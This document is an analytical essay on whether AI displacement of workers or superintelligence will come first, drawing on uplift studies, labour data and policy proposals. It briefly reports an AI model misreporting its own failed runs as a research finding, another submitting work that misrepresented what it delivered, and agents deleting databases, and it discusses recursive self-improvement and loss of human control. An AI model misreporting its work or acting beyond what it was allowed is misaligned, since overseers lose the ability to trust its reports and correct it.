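Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that the economic and social effects of AI will come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). They expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but to spread in much the same way as earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 ICML talk that builds on the pair's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan (2026) said that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

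They distinguish between inventing a method, such as a language model; turning it into products, such as an AI code editor; early adoption; and the adaptation of whole industries. Most of the delay comes after the product exists, because people have to find out what it is good for and then change their organisations, and sometimes the law, to suit it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think some parts of a job will be hard to automate. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. In software, AI already does much of the second part, so they don't expect mass layoffs as it gets better at writing code. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so companies compete on the decisions AI can't yet make.

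In September 2026, Narayanan went further and predicted that even automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break. He argued that people can hand work to AI if they understand it well enough to specify it as a task, but that they would still do the essential, hard-to-formalise work between the tasks. In the insurance example, this work would always remain as an eleventh task.

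This argument is persuasive about today's AI but less persuasive about human-level AI. Understanding what customers need and deciding what to build are cognitive tasks, even if nobody can write down how to do them, so a human-level AI could do them by definition.

Responsibility is different, because a society can require a person to be accountable however capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor want liability law and regulation to require this. If that worked, people would keep the part of their work that gives them influence, and gradual disempowerment might not happen at all.

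But firms would be under pressure to let the accountable person approve decisions without properly examining them, since careful checking takes time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised AI agents deleting company databases make the news because they are unusual. They acknowledge there is little data on whether poorly supervised use is becoming more common in high-stakes work.

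Narayanan says in the keynote that his framework holds unless something, such as self-improving AI, causes a break with the past. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts such a break within 2 to 10 years, after which AI would be capable enough to make his estimates of its limits irrelevant. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will soon improve itself far beyond human ability, and they could agree that today's AI will spread slowly.

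The timing argument works only if displacement is slow and the takeoff is fast. Narayanan expects slow adoption, but he doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. If he is right about both, displacement could continue for decades before superintelligence arrives.

### What could make displacement sudden?

Firms can increase the supply of AI faster than they could with earlier technologies. Training a new accountant takes years, but once one AI can do an accountant's job, a company can run another copy as soon as it has the chips. If one AI spends a year learning to handle unusual tax returns, every copy can have that experience the next day.

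New firms could also avoid the slow process of reorganising old ones. A start-up that uses AI for everything from the start has no existing managers to persuade or staff to lay off. If it can do the same work for half the price, established firms may lose their customers before they can reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor describe investors buying dentistry and accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, but say that this may turn out to be hype.

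Such firms would still need licences, insurance and customers who trust them, so a new bank couldn't open as soon as its software was ready. The threat to established firms is greatest where customers can switch easily and the law doesn't require a professional, as in translation or graphic design. Hospitals, courts and schools would probably change much more slowly.

Demand can also jump once AI becomes reliable enough. Suppose a job has 20 steps and AI has the same chance of getting each one right.

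| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the job without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If an AI does 95% of tasks correctly, a person has to check everything, and the employer may save very little. At 99.9%, the employer might check only a few tasks in a hundred and need far fewer people. A modest improvement in the AI can turn a tool few firms find worthwhile into a replacement for most of the staff, so years of slow adoption would be poor evidence that adoption would stay slow.

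Finally, AI could do much of the work of adopting it. It could connect its own software to a company's records, rewrite procedures and prepare applications to regulators. This would help least where the delay is deliberate, for example because voters want a human doctor to make the final decision.

### A late start and a fast finish

If people keep finding work for as long as AI lacks some important ability, lasting displacement can't begin until AI has almost every important ability. Karnofsky's comparison supported the same conclusion. Patel (2026) takes a similar view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He expects superintelligence by 2030, but thinks it is totally wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He thinks today's models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

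A late start helps the timing argument because displacement gets little or no head start. If it begins only when human-level AI arrives, D equals H in the condition H + T < D + L, which becomes simply

T < L

Superintelligence then comes first if the takeoff interval is shorter than the time AI takes to displace workers. With a takeoff interval of one year, almost any realistic adoption lag would be long enough for that to happen.

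But the same reasoning suggests that displacement could be fast once it begins. By then, AI would lack no important ability, firms would have had years to adjust to it, and displaced workers would have no other occupation to move into. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2033. If displacement began in 2026 with weaker AI and took 12 years, people would reach the point of no return in 2038, five years after superintelligence. If it began in 2030 and took only two years, they would reach it in 2032, a year before superintelligence.

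How quickly AI could displace workers depends on the kind of work. In office work that the law doesn't protect, the supply of chips might allow almost complete displacement within about three years, although firms that waited for workers to leave voluntarily would take much longer. Regulated professions and physical work could easily take more than a decade. The timing argument is therefore fairly safe if the takeoff interval is a year or less. If it is five years, the result depends on whether people could still regain their influence after losing most office jobs but few others.

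People may also start to lose influence long before their wages fall, since directors could keep their salaries while AI made their decisions. If this happened across the economy while nine in ten tasks were automated, the later drop in wages would be the wrong date to compare with the arrival of superintelligence.

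## Which has moved faster so far, AI research or displacement?

AI research has sped up a good deal since late 2025, while employment in the United States has hardly changed. In October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In November 2026, US unemployment was 4.0%.

We would expect this pattern if the timing argument were right, but the early years of a slow displacement would look the same. The measurements also vary a lot in quality, and people often cite them to answer questions they don't address.

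### How much faster do programmers work with AI?

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The most careful measurements come from two experiments in which METR randomly chose whether a developer could use AI on each task.

In a first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. A second, which began in August 2025, collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers (METR, 2026). The ten who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. These results correspond to a coding uplift of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both margins of error include no effect.

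METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected it to help most tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed also didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

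This kind of selection can hide a large effect. If AI halved the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the others, a developer who submitted only the others would appear to gain nothing from AI.

Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher figures. The average estimate of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over the seven months to April 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

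People are poor judges of their own speed. Developers in METR's first experiment believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Code volume is also an imperfect measure. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

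The AI Futures Project tries to reconcile these sources. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was 2, where 1 means that AI makes no difference. He estimated that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, uplift would reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 9 after fifteen.

Kokotajlo guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. With his assumed doubling time of five months, the trend would reach that level after 21 months, in spring 2028, or about a year later if the uplift in August was only 1.2. The staff surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

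| Estimate | Period | Uplift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 | Too low |
| METR, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.2 | Too low |
| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | 4 | Too high |
| Kokotajlo's median | August 2026 | 2 | Unclear |
| Anthropic staff polls | October 2026 | 12 (all work) | Too high |

Some of the differences are real, because AI improved a lot between the first row and the last. But the 2026 estimates are partly guesswork, and nobody has published a randomised experiment using models from that autumn.

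### Is AI research itself speeding up?

Much faster coding may speed up research only a little. If coding takes up a third of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the whole job gets done only 1.44 times as fast.

METR's autumn study therefore looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

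The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so one year brought roughly two years' worth of earlier progress. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. At the low end, a year would have brought only about 13 months of progress.

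The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors'. The later acceleration would also look bigger than it was if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025.

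The timing argument depends on AI having caused the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, close to Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7.

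Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw early signs that this might change.

Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress means AI is speeding up researchers' work far more than twofold. More computing power also contributes to progress, and its contribution hadn't accelerated, so software must have improved perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. If labour and computing power matter equally in software research, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra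 therefore puts the necessary speed-up at about 10 times, close to the 12 times that staff reported.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's result depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. She assumes an elasticity of 1, which means that tripling the pace of software research would take 9 times as much labour. At 0.7, the figure for manufacturing, it would take about 26 times as much. An increase that large would be hard to believe when AI still can't run the most important research by itself, so either labour substitutes for computing power fairly well or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

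METR's result still surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

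Evidence from outside Anthropic is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. But it attributes this to reasoning models, and a new kind of model can speed up progress without AI having done the research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly improving at skills useful for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

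An earlier METR test shows that AI can struggle with research problems that people have already worked on extensively. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where 82 improvements had already made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. AI agents had contributed little to the contest up to that point. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, so the test is weak evidence about the stronger models released later that year.

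In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The same month, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an unreleased Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which problems are hard for computers.

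These results make it hard to argue that AI can't produce original research. They are weaker evidence about its ability to do AI research, where testing an idea may take weeks of computing time.

### Is reality keeping up with *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project regularly compares events with its scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2026, it put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August its estimate was 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, events a year apart in the scenario would be 16 months apart in reality, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

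The forecasters are assessing their own predictions, and the result depends on their choices. For the August assessment, they dropped some older predictions about test scores and computing power. They also revised their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the scenario began, which made later progress on that measure look slower. Some predictions can't be expressed as a pace, such as the one that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen.

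The scenario has predicted coding progress and the general direction of events well. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But the scenario's accuracy so far is only modest evidence for a short takeoff interval, because it could still be wrong about what happens after AI takes over research.

### How much paid work can AI do?

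AI must be able to do people's work before it can displace them. The Remote Labor Index tests this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, professionals spent over 6,000 hours on these projects and earned more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

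| When | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November result comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026) quotes in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

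Part of the rise probably comes from better test conditions. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. These conditions are closer to how a business would use AI, but they make the earlier scores look worse by comparison.

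The test still requires human judges, even though they are expensive. An automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at about 6%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, then submitted it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. Spotting the mismatch required opening and examining the 3D file, which AI still does badly.

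AI did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so how long a task takes people is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it. Each project is also self-contained. A freelancer drawing a floor plan from a clear brief doesn't have to persuade a colleague, notice that the brief is wrong, or remember what the client disliked last year.

Even if AI does some projects well, a client may not save much. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project, about a quarter of the average professional's fee. But a client whose AI succeeds 41% of the time still has to identify the failures and pay someone to redo them.

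Epoch AI ran a stricter test, grading AI on five kinds of task from its own staff's work against the standard it expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of their work would still have needed revision if a person had handed it in.

The models did best when the task was clear. In a pilot experiment, though, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled a researcher who relied on the report.

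In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. However, two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to identify the most important findings.

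The test covers a single research organisation, and it gets harder as AI improves. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they had kept it, AI would probably have passed at least one task. The result shows that AI couldn't take over most of these researchers' work, but it doesn't count the parts AI had already taken over.

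### How many workers has AI displaced?

The US economy shows little sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That loss is tiny in a country with some 160 million jobs, and well within the survey's usual margin of error of more than 100,000. But hiring had stalled, and displacement by AI would probably appear there first, because firms often prefer leaving jobs unfilled to laying people off.

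Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals from all causes in a typical month. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since AI sounds better to investors than weak sales. Others may not mention AI when it played a part. The count also leaves out people whom companies didn't hire because they had AI.

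AI has also created jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in construction connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. But an office worker who loses a job in Chicago may be unable or unwilling to move to Texas to build a data centre, and many of the construction jobs will end once the data centres are built.

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in the same Fortune article. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. These figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write a menu and a bank that has automated most of its loan decisions each count as one business.

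The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation up to July 2025. It compares occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with occupations where AI can do few.

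After generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed. The comparison accounts for changes that affected everyone at a firm. For example, if employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 106 in the least exposed occupations, a relative fall of 13% would leave it at about 92 in the most exposed.

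Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines for young people were mostly in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself, and were much smaller in jobs where it mainly helps people do the work. Pay changed little. This fits the idea that AI first replaces the routine work that firms used to give to beginners.

The decline in early-career employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found doesn't prove that AI displaced workers. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Firms that cut back for those reasons might also have started with their newest recruits. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which makes this explanation less likely, but some of the decline came before AI could do much of the affected work. The 2025 data also don't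 cover the effects of the much better AI of 2026.

### What did each side expect?

The timing argument predicted that AI companies would use AI in their own research well before most employers replaced their staff, and that has happened. METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated while three quarters of US businesses still weren't using AI.

But a gradual loss of influence would also begin with little unemployment, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that wages might even rise at first. If displacement takes 15 years, we should expect to see very little of it in the first three.

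The pattern can therefore favour the timing argument only slightly. Suppose it had a 90% chance of appearing if superintelligence will come first, and a 70% chance if people will lose their influence first. Someone who initially thought the two outcomes equally likely should then give superintelligence a 56% chance of coming first. These percentages are invented, but any two that are close together would change the estimate only slightly.

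The evidence counts more clearly against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that several waves of automation would disrupt labour markets before AI brought explosive technological progress. So far, AI has sped up research at one leading company without disrupting the labour market much. But a doubling of the pace isn't explosive, and research may still need a largely automated economy before it can go much faster.

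Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow adoption, and employers have indeed been slow to replace people. They can also point out that METR measured progress mostly on clearly specified tasks, where they would expect AI to do best. Their doubts about AI self-improvement look weaker than they did a year ago, although people at Anthropic still direct the company's most important research.

Some of the gap between research and displacement exists because the labour market data are older. The payroll study ends before the best AI could complete even 3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so it can have had almost no effect on that month's employment. Today's job figures mostly reflect employers' decisions about weaker AI, whereas METR's figures include models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

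### Which measurements would settle it?

The most informative measurements would estimate how long each process has left. The thresholds below are illustrative guesses, and none would settle the question on its own.

| Measurement | Suggests superintelligence first | Suggests displacement first |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress, compared with 2024–25 | Over 4 times by the end of 2027 | Under 2 times until the end of 2029 |
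| AI's part in AI research | Runs most major projects alone by the end of 2027 | Still needs human direction in 2030 |
| Employment in an occupation two years after AI can do 90% of its work | Less than 10% below trend | More than 40% below trend |
| Important decisions in firms and ministries that AI makes without real human review | Under 10% when AI takes over AI research | Over 50% before then |

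The first two rows measure how soon superintelligence might come. A pace four times the old one would mean that acceleration was building on itself, because METR's doubling would have doubled again. If the pace stayed near twice the old one for years while AI got much better at coding, research would probably be limited by computing power or human judgement. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

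Outsiders would need the same measurements from several companies for these rows to be useful. A sudden rise at one company could come from a good year or a change in the tests. Anthropic may be unusual, given METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers.

The third row measures adoption lag directly. Graphic design and translation are good test cases because adoption faces few obstacles there. If AI could do 90% of graphic designers' projects by the end of 2027 and most designers still had work at the end of 2029, other occupations would probably take even longer to automate. If designers' employment instead fell by 40% or more within two years, that would show that displacement can happen quickly once AI is good enough, though hospitals and courts might not change as fast.

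Unemployment would be a worse test because it doesn't count displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs or stop looking for work. Employment by occupation and age, together with pay, would show much more. Payroll companies already have these records and could publish them every month.

The last row matters most for disempowerment, and no official statistic measures it. A bank's count of loans made with AI, for example, wouldn't show whether its staff ever overruled the system or could have explained its decisions. One possible test is to mix bad recommendations in with the AI's real ones and count how many the human reviewers catch. If they catch nine in ten, people still have real control over those decisions, but if they catch only one in ten, AI may be deciding who gets a loan even if the bank employs as many loan officers as ever.

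## Could early displacement or a deliberate slowdown change the order?

Displacement can do lasting harm before it is complete. Governments could also change the order, because a law that delays superintelligence may still allow existing AI to spread.

### When does a loss of influence become permanent?

Workers can lose bargaining power before anyone loses a job. Suppose 1,000 claims clerks at an insurance company strike. If AI can't do their work, the company stops paying claims and has to negotiate. But if AI could settle 80% of the claims, the company can wait out the strike, even if it has never dismissed a clerk.

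The clerks could still recover from this, because they can vote and a government could forbid employers from replacing strikers with AI. People reach the point of no return when they can no longer bring about such a reversal, either because they lack the political power to change the rules or because too few people are trained to do the work they want to take back.

Trained workers could become scarce before AI can do their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. The resulting shortage of trained workers gives employers more reason to buy AI, which makes the original expectation come true.

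Suppose a country has 40,000 auditors, of whom 1,000 retire each year, and students stop applying for the ten-year training. For the first ten years the number of auditors stays the same, because people already in training replace those who retire. After twenty years, 30,000 auditors are left. If the country then starts training auditors again, the first new ones qualify ten years later, when only 20,000 of the old ones remain.

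Market forces would often correct this. If AI turned out to be worse than expected, the shortage would raise auditors' pay and attract students again. The danger is greatest where AI is good enough to fill the gap so cheaply that pay never rises, but people later find they had good reasons to want human auditors.

Tax and employment law can speed up the displacement of workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must pay social security contributions and follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, but face few equivalent requirements when they use AI. A US employer owes a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and nothing comparable on a software subscription. A firm may therefore choose AI even when a person would cost the same before tax.

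### Could people reverse the early losses?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the software model discussed earlier, thinks most of these problems can wait. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he says that by the time an AI takeover or a coup by people who control AI was obvious, it might be too late to respond, and powerful opponents would be resisting. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand it, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone was losing out, they would all have a strong reason to act.

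If Davidson is right, the timing argument is stronger, because people displaced by weaker AI could still win back their influence. In the auditing example, the government could pay for training places as soon as applications fell, which would cost far less than rebuilding the profession twenty years later.

Davidson's argument depends on AI not being severely misaligned, since a government asking AI how to restore human control needs honest answers. It also works best if everyone loses influence together, but he thinks it much more likely that a few people would keep their power. Those people might have little reason to reverse the process, and everyone else might be unable to reverse it.

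People might also ignore the warnings. Davidson describes a world in which most people choose AI systems that play down the long-term risks and dismiss anyone whose AI disagrees. He offers this as his best case for the opposing view, and says he found it more convincing than he expected.

The speed of displacement also matters. A government that needs five years to recognise a problem and pass a law can cope with displacement that takes fifteen years, but probably not with displacement that takes three. Human influence would suffer most if displacement happened faster than governments could respond and superintelligence then took a long time to arrive.

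### Which changes will come first?

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths that AI's effects on the world could take.

On the first path, the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's, as expected under the timing argument. Forethought thinks the best preparation for this path would be getting ready to automate safety research, and perhaps planning a coordinated slowdown. Many other problems could wait until superintelligent AI could help.

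On the second path, the turbocharged economy, AI speeds up growth in many industries and makes many people redundant before the intelligence explosion begins. By then, AI would be a much bigger political issue, and different groups might be in power. Forethought suggests preparing laws for AI agents of roughly human ability and preventing any group of people from becoming too powerful.

The third path, epistemics first, begins with changes in how people find information, make decisions and cooperate. Good AI advisers could help governments avoid serious mistakes and reach agreements that are not possible today, but bad ones could mislead millions of people at once. It would therefore be important to find ways to measure how trustworthy these tools are before everyone depends on them.

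Forethought doubts that the silent path, in which superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise like ours, deserves most of the attention. Today's AI already seems close to being able to transform parts of society, technology rarely advances in one large jump, and adoption can be quick once a product is good enough. Some people focus on the silent path because few others would be preparing for it, but Forethought thinks they may be poorly placed to help if it happens. It also suspects the path is popular partly because such a world is easy to imagine.

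Since the essay came out in December 2025, AI research has sped up while US employment has hardly changed, which fits the silent path better than the turbocharged economy. But employment figures would be weak evidence about the third path, since officials and voters could come to rely on AI's judgement without anyone losing a job.

Forethought also thinks people can influence the order. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous, so it suggests speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people cooperate, relative to progress towards superintelligence. It would rather see society change before superintelligence arrives, although people who worry mainly about gradual disempowerment might find an early superintelligence reassuring.

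### How do displacement and AI research affect each other?

Displacing workers would give AI companies money for research. If they charged $20,000 a year for each of a million office workers replaced, they would earn $20 billion a year, which they could spend on chips. Automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo. Rapid displacement would therefore tend to bring superintelligence closer, making it less likely that displacement would finish decades before superintelligence arrived.

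A chip that is serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One policy Kokotajlo favours would require AI companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. If a company now divides its chips equally, the rule would cut its research computing by 60% and give customers 60% more. That would slow progress towards superintelligence and could speed up displacement.

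Job losses, or even just the fear of them, could also lead governments to limit AI. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, begins with warnings from industry leaders, including a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Halting data centre construction would slow both AI research and adoption, because both need more chips.

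A financial crisis might affect AI development and adoption unequally. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, AI companies would have less computing power for training better models. The existing models would still work, though, and firms with falling sales might be more eager to use them to cut staff. Adoption would also slow if AI companies had been selling below cost and had to raise their prices.

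The AI Futures Project leaves most such delays out of its forecasts by assuming that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects a political backlash should therefore move the dates later.

### Would a ban on superintelligence stop displacement?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

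The bill's effect on displacement would depend on which AI systems it covered. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That would include human-level AI, so the ban would apply well before AI became superintelligent in the sense used here. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

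Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would nevertheless outlaw some AI already in use, because it bans developing, possessing or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. If courts agreed with this reading, companies might have to withdraw their best models, which would slow both displacement and research.

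In November, Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Depending on its wording, the bill might still let people improve AI themselves and sell it to employers. By the earlier rough estimate, going from top-expert AI to superintelligence would take about six years at the recent pace. Displacement could continue during that time, so the narrower ban is more likely than the broad one to let displacement finish before superintelligence arrives.

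### How could a ten-year pause reverse the order?

Suppose displacement begins in 2026 and takes 12 years to reach the point of no return, when people lose their influence for good. Suppose also that human-level AI arrives in 2030 and the takeoff to superintelligence takes one year. Without a pause, superintelligence would arrive in 2031, seven years before the point of no return in 2038.

Suppose governments stop AI from advancing beyond human level from 2030 to 2040 but let employers keep using it. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2041, three years after the point of no return for economic disempowerment. The table adds two variations. All the dates are invented.

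| Pause | Pace of displacement | Point of no return | Superintelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 2038 | 2031 | 7 years early enough |
| 2030–2040 | Unchanged | 2038 | 2041 | 3 years too late |
| 2030–2040 | Doubles from 2030 | 2034 | 2041 | 7 years too late |
| 2030–2040 | Halves during the pause | 2043 | 2041 | 2 years early enough |

If displacement continues at the same pace, a pause reverses the order once it is longer than superintelligence's lead, which is seven years in the first row. A two-year pause for safety tests would therefore leave the order unchanged. With a ten-year pause, superintelligence would still arrive first only if something also slowed displacement.

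The effect of a pause also depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. If AI is frozen at human level, employers can spend the whole pause installing systems that can do nearly any office job. AI frozen at today's level would still cause a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, but the internet left most people with work. An early pause therefore protects human influence better than a late one, though people would also have to wait longer for benefits such as new medicines.

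### Would it be better if displacement came first?

Some people who want to delay superintelligence would welcome the reversed order. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

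The plan depends on controlling chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries would first trace nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. They would then gradually raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the best human experts and use that AI to work on alignment.

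By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work, so most displacement ends about three years before superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo prefers this order to the present course. He told Rodriguez that it would be much better if AI companies "automated miscellaneous other jobs first and saved their own job for last". If they automate their own research first, he fears that either a few people will control AI far more capable than anyone else's, or nobody will control it.

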